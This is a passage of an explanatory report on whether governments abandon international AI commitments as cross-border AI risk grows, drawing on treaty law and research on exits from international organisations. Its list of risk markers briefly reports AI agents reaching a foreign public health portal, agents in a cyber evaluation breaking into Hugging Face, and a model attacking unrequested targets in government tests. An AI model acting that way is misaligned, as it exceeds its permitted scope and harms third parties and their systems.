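# Whether states withdraw from international AI commitments as cross-border risks grow

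## What counts as withdrawal and what the hypothesis predicts

Governments have made many international commitments on artificial intelligence since 2023. These include one treaty, a series of summit declarations, joint testing (in which government institutes from several countries evaluate AI models using shared methods), a scientific panel and a dialogue at the United Nations, and agreements among smaller groups of states on chips and supply chains. The nationalist retrenchment hypothesis holds that growing cross-border problems lead governments to abandon such commitments and act alone. Applied to AI, it predicts that states will leave treaties, export control regimes (in which supplier states agree which sensitive goods to license) and testing programmes as AI systems become more able to do damage outside the country that built them.

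This worry predates most of these commitments. Days after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, Bressler (2016), in *The Problem with Brexit*, listed AI among the technologies whose misuse could be catastrophic and warned that a retreat from international institutions would leave humanity poorly placed to handle them. Patrick (2023), in *Rules of Order*, a survey of global governance for the Carnegie Endowment, described nations turning inward just as the need for collective action peaked. MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026* quotes a similar passage from the World Economic Forum's annual risk report.

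These writers describe two trends occurring together, but the hypothesis requires that one cause the other. Patrick listed the causes as US–China rivalry, Russia's war in Ukraine, the spread of power to emerging states, a retreat from globalisation and a revival of sovereignty-minded nationalism. He blamed the crisis of cooperation as much on the would-be problem-solvers as on the problems. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, came closer to a causal explanation at Davos in January 2026. In the transcript Global News published, he said that the institutions middle-sized powers rely on were under threat, and that many countries were concluding that they must develop more autonomy in energy, food, minerals, finance and supply chains. He warned that "a world of fortresses" would be poorer and more fragile. But he attributed the push for autonomy to failing institutions and gave little weight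 to the growth of the problems themselves.

Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, doubts that less cooperation is a disaster. In *National Sovereignty's Silver Lining* (Diplomatic Courier, June 2023), he argued that cross-border effects alone cannot justify global rules, because nearly every policy has them. A government that doubles its budget for training engineers will hurt foreign competitors, but nobody thinks those competitors should have a say in the decision.

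He does allow two exceptions, which Rodrik (2019) worked out formally in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*. The first is a policy that benefits a country only by harming others, such as restricting sales of a rare metal to exploit a monopoly. The second is the global public good. Suppose the welfare of country *h* depends on its own policy *a_h* and on a shared good *G*, the sum of all countries' policies weighted by country size γ. If *h* tightens its policy slightly, its welfare changes by the direct effect at home plus γ_h times the value it places on *G*. For a small country γ_h is close to zero, so the second term is negligible. If the policy is costly at home, as carbon controls are, the country does as little as it can, and so do the others. A common agreement can then make them all better off if they are similar enough or if its terms allow for their differences.

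AI safety partly fits this pattern, since a country that restrains its developers bears the losses itself and shares the benefits with others. But the United States and China lead the field, and each would suffer a good part of any damage itself, which gives it a reason to act with or without a treaty. Similarly, in his climate example, Rodrik welcomed American green subsidies and European carbon tariffs, though both were unilateral. A state can therefore leave an agreement without neglecting the problem. Rodrik questions how much harm withdrawal does, which leaves open whether states are withdrawing. More recently, Stiglitz and Rodrik (2026), in *Rethinking Global Governance*, proposed a minimalist framework that calls for strong agreements in some policy areas and tight limits on agreements in others.

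### How a state leaves

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states agreed in 1969 and which took effect in January 1980, sets the general rules on leaving treaties (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. It defines a *party* as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force.

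Signing a treaty often does not make a state a party to it. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state becomes a party only after it ratifies and the treaty enters into force. Until then, Article 18 obliges a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed but never ratified therefore has nothing to withdraw from. It can leave the treaty unratified or announce that it will not join. This distinction matters for the one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, which states sign first and ratify later.

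A party can leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012), the most common withdrawal clauses require advance notice, most often of twelve or six months. The notice tends to be a letter of two or three paragraphs giving the date of departure. Most treaties do not require the state to explain its decision, with arms control treaties the main exception. The legal paperwork therefore seldom shows why a state left, and evidence of its reasons has to come from speeches, memos and earlier conduct.

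A state must meet all its treaty obligations during the notice period, and after leaving it remains responsible for breaches it committed before the exit took effect. Helfer reads these rules as a deterrent, since a government cannot withdraw and immediately do what the treaty forbade. The state can also revoke its notice before the exit takes effect, under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, so an announced exit may never happen.

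Some treaties have no exit clause. Helfer cites a study of 142 agreements, of which 60 per cent had one. Almost all the human rights agreements did, compared with fewer than half of the security agreements. Under Article 56, a party may not withdraw from a treaty that lacks an exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party that does withdraw must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea tried to denounce the main UN covenant on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the covenant did not permit withdrawal, and North Korea later resumed its reporting to the committee.

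Membership of an international organisation usually rests on a founding treaty, so the same law applies, subject to the organisation's own rules, though practice has been looser. The Soviet Union and eight eastern European states left the World Health Organization without an exit clause to rely on. When they returned, they accepted that their absence would be described as a pause in participation, and they paid part of the missed dues. Helfer also describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, and then rejoined. An exit can therefore be a bargaining move, which suggests that the government has not given up on cooperation.

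Other memberships, such as that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, have no treaty of their own. According to Pulver, in *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*, the Trump administration told federal employees in 2025 to stay out of the panel's next report, and only later put the panel on a list of bodies that the United States was leaving. The United States had therefore withdrawn in practice before it was listed as leaving.

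A declaration differs from all of these because the states that endorse it do not intend it to create obligations under international law. It falls outside Article 2, so a state has no party status to end, no notice to serve and nothing to denounce. A government drops a declaration by ignoring it, publicly disowning it, or staying away from the next one. Withdrawal from technical programmes such as joint testing leaves even less of a trace. These programmes run on staff time, shared methods and budgets, so an institute that stops sending people has left in practice without formally withdrawing.

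### Five forms of disengagement

Withdrawal in the strict sense is thus one member of a family. The wider term, disengagement, covers five kinds of conduct:

- Exit: the state formally ends a membership or obligation it already had. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the UN climate convention and 65 other bodies, as Semafor's *US withdraws from key UN climate treaty and 65 other groups* (2026) reported.
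- Refusing to join: the state stays out of something that others take on. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*.
- Staying but blocking: the state keeps its seat and uses it to stop decisions. Patrick's example is Russia in the UN Security Council during the wars in Syria and Ukraine.
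- Staying but doing less: the state remains a member while it cuts money, staff or attention. The United States stopped funding the UN Population Fund before it announced that it would leave, as Amnesty International's *International withdrawals are a vindictive effort to tear apart a global system* points out.
- Moving to another grouping: the state takes its cooperation elsewhere. Iceland denounced the whaling convention in 1992 and, with other pro-whaling states, set up a rival body for the North Atlantic; it rejoined the convention in 2002.

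Counting only formal exits would miss most withdrawal from AI commitments, because AI has one treaty and many declarations, programmes and dialogues. For example, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a modest text on military AI at earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. In 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the military AI declaration, a drop that a register of treaty actions would not record.

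Counting every refusal as withdrawal would be too broad, because a state that never joined has abandoned nothing and may have refused because it disliked the particular text. Yasmin Afina, a researcher who advised on the military AI process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. Refusal is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than exit, but it is stronger evidence when the state had accepted an earlier version.

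Moving to another grouping only partly fits the hypothesis. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports that the United States and nine other participants in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, signed a further declaration in November 2026. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a draft American letter that would make dozens of countries choose between a US-led AI coalition and China's framework. Both articles come from Chinese state newspapers and are hostile to the policy, but even they describe the United States as seeking partners and excluding a rival rather than acting alone.

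### Three predictions

If growing AI risk causes states to withdraw from their commitments, withdrawals should become more frequent as the risk grows, follow rises in risk, and spread from one state to others.

The frequency of withdrawal should be measured against the number of commitments states could leave, which for AI was far smaller in 2023 than in 2026. Helfer reports that, after allowing for the growth in ratifications, the rate of treaty exit held steady or fell slightly over the half-century before 2004. Counting decisions and states also gives a fairer picture than counting bodies. The American list of January 2026 contains 66 bodies, but it was one decision by one government. Amnesty International notes that the list included a forum under the UN Human Rights Council, which the United States had already left. A flat or falling rate of withdrawal while risk climbs would count against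 the prediction, and so would a period in which states joined more commitments than they left.

Timing is hard to test because AI capability has risen almost continuously since 2023, so any exit after that year follows a rise in risk, whatever its cause. Stronger evidence would be exits that cluster after particular jumps or incidents, and governments that mention the danger when they leave. The announcement is the date to use, because a notice period can delay the legal exit by a year, though the announcement may itself come after the real change in conduct. Exits that came before the jumps, or whose stated reasons had nothing to do with the risk, would count against the prediction. The White House, for instance, called the 66 bodies "wasteful, ineffective, or harmful" and spoke of saving taxpayers' money.

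By contrast, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, expect a crisis to bring states together. They point to the nuclear safety norms that followed the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and to the bank rules and the Financial Stability Board that followed the 2007–08 financial crash. After the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities and clarified norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. They cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and think crises produce good rules mainly where institutions and expertise already exist. New agreements soon after an AI incident would favour their view over the hypothesis.

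If states do not respond to an incident, neither view gains much support, because Wilkinson and colleagues have a separate explanation for deadlock. In their account, the United States sees no reason to bind its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. This rivalry could keep both countries out of an agreement even if the risk did not grow.

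Spread is the easiest of the three to see but also the easiest to misread. If several states leave soon after the first, the first exit may have led to the others (contagion), or a shared grievance may have led each state to leave independently. A government citing another's departure, or hesitating because of it, would be evidence of contagion. If no other state follows the first, that counts against the prediction. Pulver cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, as saying that the United States will be the only nation outside the climate convention.

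### Risk markers, 2023 to 2026

Testing the timing requires dated evidence that cross-border AI risk had grown. The markers below are measurements and incidents. They exclude statements of opinion, such as the one Patrick mentions from May 2023, in which several hundred technologists warned that AI threatened human extinction.

- March 2023, as a starting point: OpenAI released GPT-4. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) it gave GPT-4 about 3.5 minutes.
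- Spring 2026: METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, in March. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it reported at least 16 hours on the same measure. METR considers its tasks unreliable beyond that length, so the figure is a floor.
- May 2026: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Recent models' results on its cyber tasks ran ahead of the trend since 2024.
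- June 2026: an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The episode became public in September.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.
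- September 2026: the UK institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In simulation, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, according to The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

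The measurements show what models can do under test, and the two incidents show agents reaching real systems outside the laboratory. The Australian Medicare incident is the clearer example of cross-border harm, because an American company's agent entered another country's public service. It also shows why each marker needs the date on which governments could have learned of it, since the incident cannot explain a decision that a government took in July unless someone had told that government about it privately. The Hugging Face attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

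## Why states leave international organizations

As a cross-border danger grows, an agreement to contain it becomes more valuable to its members, but it also tends to leave them with less control. Governments that face a larger risk want an international organisation to monitor more, enforce more and decide faster, and each new power takes a decision out of national hands. The nationalist retrenchment hypothesis rests on this loss of control. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) distinguishes two ways that states hand over control. They pool authority when they accept binding majority votes that can go against them, and they delegate it when they give an independent secretariat tasks such as monitoring or settling disputes. A government cannot veto a pooled decision it dislikes, and voters may punish it for the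 result, so leaving can look like the only way to escape the policy.

Fear of a rival can also lead a state to withdraw. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt treats security agreements as a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which each state would gain by breaking the agreement while the others keep it, and states care about who comes out ahead. The more powerful the restricted technology, the more a rival could gain by cheating or staying outside the agreement. A government might therefore want to leave when the agreement matters most.

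The opposite argument goes back to the political scientist Robert Keohane's work in the 1980s. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) summarises it. Organisations make agreements easier to reach and give governments information about one another. They also make it more likely that the same states will meet again, so a state that cheats now can face consequences later. A government facing a larger danger has more use for these services and gains more from any given reduction in the danger.

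This example, in which both the rule and the numbers are invented, illustrates what decides between the two arguments. A state expects damage *D* from a cross-border danger, membership of an organisation removes a share *r* of that damage, and the constraints of membership impose a burden *c*. The state stays while *r* × *D* exceeds *c*. With *D* = 100, *r* = 0.1 and *c* = 8, membership prevents 10 in damage and imposes a burden of 8, so the state stays. If the danger doubles to *D* = 200, membership prevents 20. The state leaves if the constraints have tightened until *c* = 25. If *c* has risen only to 15, it stays, and its net gain has grown from 2 to 5.

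A doubling of the danger does not by itself determine whether a state leaves. In this example, the cost of constraint has to rise to more than two and a half times its old level before the state leaves. Rivalry affects *r*. If an important rival stays outside and membership now removes only 7 per cent of the damage, the saving at *D* = 200 is 14, and the state leaves even with *c* at 15. The values also differ between members. If one government faces a cost of 25 and its neighbours face 15, the same rise in danger drives that government out and gives its neighbours more reason to stay.

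### A century of exits

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) provides the fullest record of state exits, listing 488 between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were withdrawals. The other 101 were suspensions, in which the remaining members shut a state out for breaking the organisation's rules, often after a coup or a stolen election.

The study covers only formal intergovernmental organisations, meaning treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The academic project Correlates of War lists 534 of them. No common register records departures, so the two researchers searched news archives and supplemented the results with the organisations' own archives and other published work.

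Withdrawal is rare. The 387 cases work out at three or four a year worldwide. According to the researchers' explainer for Good Authority, a political science site, they involve 127 countries but only 90 of the organisations, so more than four-fifths of the organisations never had a member withdraw. The researchers, who have extended the count to 2026, see no rise over the past 10 to 15 years. Because the number of organisations and memberships has grown, the rate per membership gives even less evidence of a wave of withdrawals.

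The reliance on news reports probably does not explain this result. Newspapers and databases cover recent decades better than the 1920s, so the most likely error is missing early exits. Adding them would raise the early numbers and make the recent ones lower by comparison.

The steady average hides three peaks:

- 1935–1940: the Axis powers and some European and Latin American states left the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, and the International Labour Organization.
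- 1949–1952: the Soviet Union and seven eastern European states left bodies including the World Health Organization and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and set up regional organisations of their own.
- 1979: the Iranian Revolution set off withdrawals from the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance in the Middle East.

The paper attributes the peaks to geopolitical upheaval. The hypothesis concerns governments that retreat from a problem threatening all of them, and the departures from the League in the 1930s fit it only in part. States did leave as the cross-border danger of war grew, but Germany, Italy and Japan were the main source of that danger, and leaving spared them even the mild sanctions that the League had attempted.

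Much of the impression of a wave of withdrawals comes from announcements. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to withdraw. In 2018 Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. He won lower costs for the United States and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. That year he also threatened to leave NATO, and other members sped up their plans to spend 2 per cent of national income on defence. They had accepted that target in 2014, so the threat may have affected the timing more than their willingness to spend.

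About half of the states that have left an international organisation have later rejoined it. The United States has left UNESCO and rejoined it twice, and has announced a third departure. The true share of temporary exits may be higher, because a state that left in 2020 has had far less time to return than one that left in 1950. In the first year or two after a state leaves an AI body, observers cannot tell whether the exit will last or the next government will reverse it.

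### Leaving as a way to bargain

In *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue that some states announce a withdrawal and then stay, or leave and then return, because withdrawal is usually a negotiating tactic. They build on the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1970 that a dissatisfied member of a failing organisation can either complain and press for change (voice) or leave (exit).

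In their account, states compromise when they found an organisation, and the bargain suits them at the time. Later, national interests, the balance of power and the organisation itself change. A dissatisfied member first uses ordinary tools such as votes, money, leadership posts and private deals. When those fail, it threatens to leave, and the other members face losing its money, market or cooperation. If they do not give way, it has to leave or back down.

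Two kinds of state should be the most likely to leave an international organization. The first is a preference outlier, a member whose policy aims have moved far from those of the others. It is more dissatisfied than they are and less able to find allies for reform. The second is a state in decline. Its bargaining position will be weaker in ten years than it is now, so it has reason to force a decision early, while a rising state can wait.

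In the invented example, membership saves one state 20 but imposes a burden of 25. Suppose the other members would lose 30 if it left, and could reduce its burden to 18 by loosening the constraints, at a loss to themselves of 10. Both sides would do better than if the state left, so its threat to leave should lead to a new bargain rather than an exit. Real negotiations go wrong because the other members cannot see the state's true burden. A government with a burden of 15 can make the same threat as one with a burden of 25, and a government that bluffs too often loses its credibility.

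The evidence is strongest for the claim about outliers. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild reanalysed an earlier version of the data, with 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014, and also found that states whose preferences diverged from the average member's were more likely to leave. They measured preferences using votes in the UN General Assembly, which reflect a state's general alignment in world politics but are a rough guide to its views on specific issues such as fisheries or postal rates.

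The evidence that declining states are more likely to leave is weaker. In the same reanalysis, a fall in a state's military and industrial capabilities was associated with more exits, as the bargaining account predicts, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

According to the Good Authority explainer, a desire to negotiate change motivated two-thirds of withdrawals. That figure depends on inferring governments' motives. Notices of withdrawal seldom give any, and a government leaving for domestic reasons may still prefer to present itself as a frustrated reformer.

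Most states with outlying preferences never leave an international organization. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations*, a conference draft by Weyrauch (2021), notes that statistical models based on divergent preferences predict many withdrawals that never happen. He proposes that governments act on their dissatisfaction only when they expect little domestic opposition to leaving. Coalition governments offer a test of this idea, but the research he reviews points both ways. A small fringe party may pull a coalition out of an organization, or a moderate partner may veto the exit. If Weyrauch is right, two governments that view an agreement the same way can treat it differently because of who sits in their cabinets.

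Leaving also makes later cooperation harder, which helps to explain why so many dissatisfied states stay. Among all multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt identified 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave while the others remained bound. He excluded later departures from the same treaty because governments might have seen them coming. He then compared how other countries behaved before and after each exit. The remaining parties ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the leaver over the following seven years, while countries that had never joined the treaty did not change their behaviour.

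Exits that drew more public attention did more damage. The damage from leaving security and economic agreements spread into other fields, while the effects of leaving a human rights or environmental treaty stayed within the field. Schmidt examines in detail France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO agreement on the status of forces. France's allies knew it was coming but still reacted angrily and looked for ways to punish France.

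Suppose that a state that leaves in the invented example would also lose 6 in cooperation elsewhere. The state with a saving of 20 and a cost of 25 would gain 5 from leaving and lose 6, so it stays, though dissatisfied. Such losses slow states' responses to any change in risk. A government may put up with a bad bargain for years and then leave over something minor, and the date of its exit would then be a poor guide to when the bargain went bad.

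On the bargaining account, exits depend on how far members disagree about a problem, which does not necessarily increase as the danger grows. A new risk could pull members' aims apart if some want strict controls and others want to race ahead, and the outliers might then leave. It could also bring their aims closer together, which would make exits rarer.

### The dispute over nationalism

In their first study, published in 2019, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested the popular explanation that nationalism drives states out of organisations. They found no link from 1975 to 2014, the period for which they had data on domestic politics. They measured nationalism using the Database of Political Institutions, which records whether parties emphasise national or ethnic identity in their platforms.

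Replying to an earlier study in the same journal, the *Review of International Organizations*, Seung-Whan Choi argued that it should have measured the nationalism of leaders rather than parties. Leaders take countries out of organisations, he argued, and a leader can be far more nationalist than his or her party's platform. His example was Trump's 2020 announcement that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. He also objected that the study counted the nationalism of opposition parties, used party data that captured only right-wing nationalism, and left economic conditions out of its models. When he looked at leaders instead, he found that nationalism does raise withdrawals.

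In *On IGO withdrawal by states vs leaders, and exogenous measures for inference*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2021) defend their focus on withdrawal by states rather than leaders. Leaders cannot always carry out the withdrawals they threaten. After Trump hinted in 2018 at leaving NATO, Congress passed a resolution that the president "shall not withdraw" the United States from it. Voters can also decide, as they did in Britain's referendum on the European Union and Greenland's on the European Economic Community.

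They also rejected the criticisms of their method. They had tested six models, using two measures of nationalism for each of the executive, the government as a whole and the opposition. The database codes parties of the left, right and centre. Their tests included economic growth, and they had also matched similar cases so that growth would not distort the comparison.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nationalist states may leave no more often than others even if nationalist leaders do, provided that parliaments, courts and waiting periods stop many of those leaders. Choi's question is arguably more relevant to the hypothesis, since it concerns governments that turn inward. However, if the people who rate leaders know which ones pulled out of organisations, they may score those leaders as more nationalist for that reason, which would make the link partly circular. Party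 platforms written before the decision avoid that problem but are a blunter measure.

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild used a blunt measure of nationalism, which counts a country as nationalist if any of its parties emphasises national or ethnic identity. In their main model, the odds of leaving an international organization in a given year were about 1.4 times as high for nationalist countries as for others. The margin of error, calculated from their reported standard error, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7 times. The effect was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent both with nationalism making no difference and with it more than doubling the odds.

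As further evidence against nationalism as a cause of withdrawal, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that nationalist and populist governments are much more common than withdrawals, and that many such governments never leave an organisation. But hardly any government of any kind leaves one in a typical year, so it is more useful to compare rates. Their explainer reports that countries with populist leaders complain more loudly about organisations but do not leave them at a higher rate.

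Even if Choi is right, he tested only whether nationalism leads to exit. The hypothesis also requires growing cross-border problems to cause the nationalism, or to cause exit directly, and neither side tested that. The closest available test concerns economic ties. The Good Authority explainer reports that countries do not become more likely to withdraw as they become more deeply connected to the world economy, which counts against the idea that exposure to what happens abroad makes governments leave. But economic ties are an imperfect stand-in for a growing danger, because trade and investment bring benefits as well as risks.

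### Whether stronger organisations drive members out

Studies of organisations' authority more directly address the cost of constraint, *c*, in the invented example. If growing risk leads states to create powerful organisations, and that power drives states to leave, then risk could indirectly cause withdrawal.

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found support for the first half of that chain. They analysed about 162,000 observations, each covering one state's membership of one organisation in one year. They measured pooling by whether an organisation's decisions are binding and whether it takes them by majority vote. They measured delegation on a scale that gives extra weight to an independent secretariat and adds points for monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement. With other factors held at their average, pooling more than doubled the probability of exit. Delegation also raised it, but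 only after 1990; they detected no effect during the Cold War.

The effect was stronger in democracies, which fits the argument about voters. It was strongest when a democracy belonged to an organisation whose other members had very different preferences or were mostly autocracies. The example given is the United States, which left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1995. The organisation's staff and most of its members had resisted American demands, American business groups were complaining, and the US government accused the organisation of poor management and anti-market advice.

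Other researchers disagree. In *Are authoritative international organizations challenged more?*, Dijkstra and Ghassim studied both criticisms and withdrawals, using a method designed for events that can recur. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the study found no relationship between authority and withdrawals. The policy brief also reports no systematic link after several tests.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild made their own indicators of authority because the standard databases cover too few organisations to study withdrawals, which are rare. Their indicators correlate strongly with the standard ones, but they describe their own as rough. The results rest on only 188 exits, about one for every 860 years of membership, so coding a handful of cases differently could affect them. The paper was also a draft for a seminar, so its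 result deserves less confidence than one that several teams had reproduced.

If the authority effect is real, states can be expected to leave bodies that can outvote them or that police them through independent staff. Where an arrangement has neither feature, backlash over lost sovereignty would give states little reason to leave, however fast the danger grows.

### Whether exits spread

Withdrawals have rarely spread from one state to another. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe most as one-offs, in which one state has a specific complaint about one organisation. When exits cluster, it is usually because one country is leaving several bodies. Canada did this in the early 2010s, when it passed an austerity budget and then left the UN's tourism organisation, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau.

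They make an exception for powerful leavers. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight states followed it:

| Year | States leaving |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Lithuania |
| 2013 | New Zealand |
| 2014 | France, Portugal |
| 2015 | Belgium |
| 2016 | Denmark, Greece |
| 2017 | Slovakia |

A large member's exit can cause others to leave because the remaining states must pay more and get less. But a shared grievance would also produce a sequence like this one. The United States had left the same organisation over similar complaints 17 years before, so donor dissatisfaction was not new in 2012. Seven of the eight followers belonged to the European Union, and Greece and Portugal had recently cut public spending under bailout programmes. Tight budgets might have led several of the eight to leave even if Britain had stayed.

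The International Whaling Commission is an example of states leaving over a shared grievance. Disputes over quotas led several whaling states to threaten to leave in 1959, and the Netherlands did. It returned in 1962, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. After the commission agreed to a moratorium on whaling in 1982, Canada left that year, and Japan decided to leave in 2018 after many failed attempts to negotiate. These states were not following a leader; they disliked the same policy and reached their limits at different times.

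The statistical evidence for contagion looks much stronger than the evidence from these cases. In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's model, the odds of a state leaving were about 21 times higher if the largest economy in the organisation had left the year before, the biggest effect they found. The margin of error is wide, from about 7 times to about 63 times, because the largest economy seldom leaves. The one-year window would also miss most of the five-year chain of withdrawals that followed Britain's. And the model cannot distinguish a state that copies the largest member from one that shares its complaint.

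Exits can also discourage imitation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) contrast the domino argument with political scientist Stefanie Walter's deterrence argument. Exit looks attractive to others if the remaining members accommodate the leaver, but if the leaver has a hard time, voters elsewhere become warier of leaving. Popular support for integration rose in other European Union member states after Britain's referendum on leaving and its long and difficult departure.

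The same article examines whether organisations survive when members leave. The League of Nations, the obvious warning, had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in April 1946. To see whether the League was typical, the authors tracked 532 organisations from 1909 and compared the survival of those that lost members with that of those that did not. On average, withdrawals made no difference, and neither did the departure of a larger group. The exit of a founding member made an organisation less likely to survive. The exit of an economically powerful member was associated with a better chance of survival, which surprised the authors. In their case studies, the powerful state's departure prompted reforms, or removed a source of pressure and allowed the remaining members to unite.

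An organisation can survive the loss of a major member and still do much less about the problem it was set up to manage, especially if that member causes a large share of the problem.

### How often states leave treaties

States also leave treaties that have no organisation attached, and they do so more often. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 denunciations of and withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, with about one every ten days from 1975 onwards. Legal scholars had assumed that such exits hardly ever happened, so he compiled the first systematic count from the records of the UN and other bodies that keep treaties.

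| Count | Period | What the author counted | Exits | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 1914–2022 | Withdrawals from formal organisations | 387 | 534 organisations |
| Helfer | 1945–2004 | All exits from multilateral treaties | 1,547 | 32,021 ratifications |
| Schmidt | 1945–2010 | Exits that left the other parties bound | 572 | 74,255 ratifications |

Helfer's and Schmidt's totals differ greatly, largely because they count different kinds of exit. Helfer includes routine withdrawals, such as when a foreign ministry clears out treaties that no longer serve any purpose. He also includes states that leave an old agreement because they have just joined its replacement, as some labour and shipping conventions require, and he calls these exits cooperative. Schmidt sought to count only contentious departures. The two also evidently counted ratifications differently,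 so the exit rates implied by their figures are not comparable.

According to Helfer, only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member through withdrawal by the end of 2004. The share was 14 per cent among treaties from the first five post-war years and fell steadily for later ones. Helfer suggests that treaties may have something like a shelf life, but at least part of the pattern arises because states had more time to leave the older treaties. Under either explanation, few states leave young treaties. International commitments on AI date almost entirely from 2023 or later, so a small number of formal exits by late 2026 would be normal even if growing cross-border risks do lead states to withdraw.

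Exit clauses make governments more willing to accept a commitment, and sometimes a deeper one, because they know they can leave if it turns out badly. The same clauses let them leave when the commitment becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will invest less in the agreement. Negotiators have to balance the two effects. Helfer found clauses that allow exit at any time, clauses that forbid it for a fixed number of years, and clauses that allow it only at set intervals or on a single occasion. A field with generous exit clauses could therefore have both more members and more departures than a field with strict ones, and its departures would not mean that cooperation was failing.

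### What the counts miss about AI

Most AI commitments fall outside all these datasets. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas exclude informal groups such as the G7, whose membership can vary from one summit to the next. They also exclude treaties with no permanent headquarters, such as the New START nuclear agreement; bodies with no independent secretariat, such as the UN Human Rights Council; and executive agreements such as the Paris climate accord. Their rules would count a state's withdrawal from the Council of Europe but not a withdrawal from only the Council's convention on AI. Helfer's method would count the latter. None of the datasets covers summit declarations or joint testing programmes.

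These rules already affect which withdrawals are counted outside AI. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 bodies, of which the Good Authority explainer classes six as formal intergovernmental organisations. The explainer still calls six an unprecedented shift, since the United States had never left more than two in a year. The dataset would include those six and omit the other 60.

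The data on organisations also leave out members that stay but block decisions or do less. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe the United States doing both, by delaying payments to the UN and stopping the World Trade Organization from appointing judges to its appeals body. A government unhappy with an AI arrangement can also do either, with fewer consequences for itself than if it left publicly.

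The record of formal organisations could understate or overstate how often states will leave loose AI commitments. States may abandon them more often because they are easy to leave, perhaps with little damage to relations. Or governments may not bother to leave, since they can let a commitment lapse if it places no burden on them. Schmidt studied only public written agreements because other forms of cooperation lack well-defined, visible entry and exit. There is therefore no reliable base rate for AI, and the evidence has to come from individual cases: what a government did, whether it had already diverged from the other members, whether it asked for changes before it left, and what the others did next.

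## Recent exits over climate, health and landmines

Since 2020, a pandemic has killed millions of people, the climate has continued to warm, and Russia has invaded Ukraine. These dangers all cross borders. Over the same period, the United States withdrew from the main agreements on climate and health, Argentina announced that it would also leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and five countries bordering Russia withdrew from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

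### The American list of 66 bodies

On 4 February 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a review of every international organisation that the United States belonged to and supported, and of every treaty to which it was a party. After Secretary of State Marco Rubio reported his findings, Trump signed a memorandum on 7 January 2026 telling federal agencies to leave 66 bodies as soon as possible. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the United Nations and 31 inside it. For the UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

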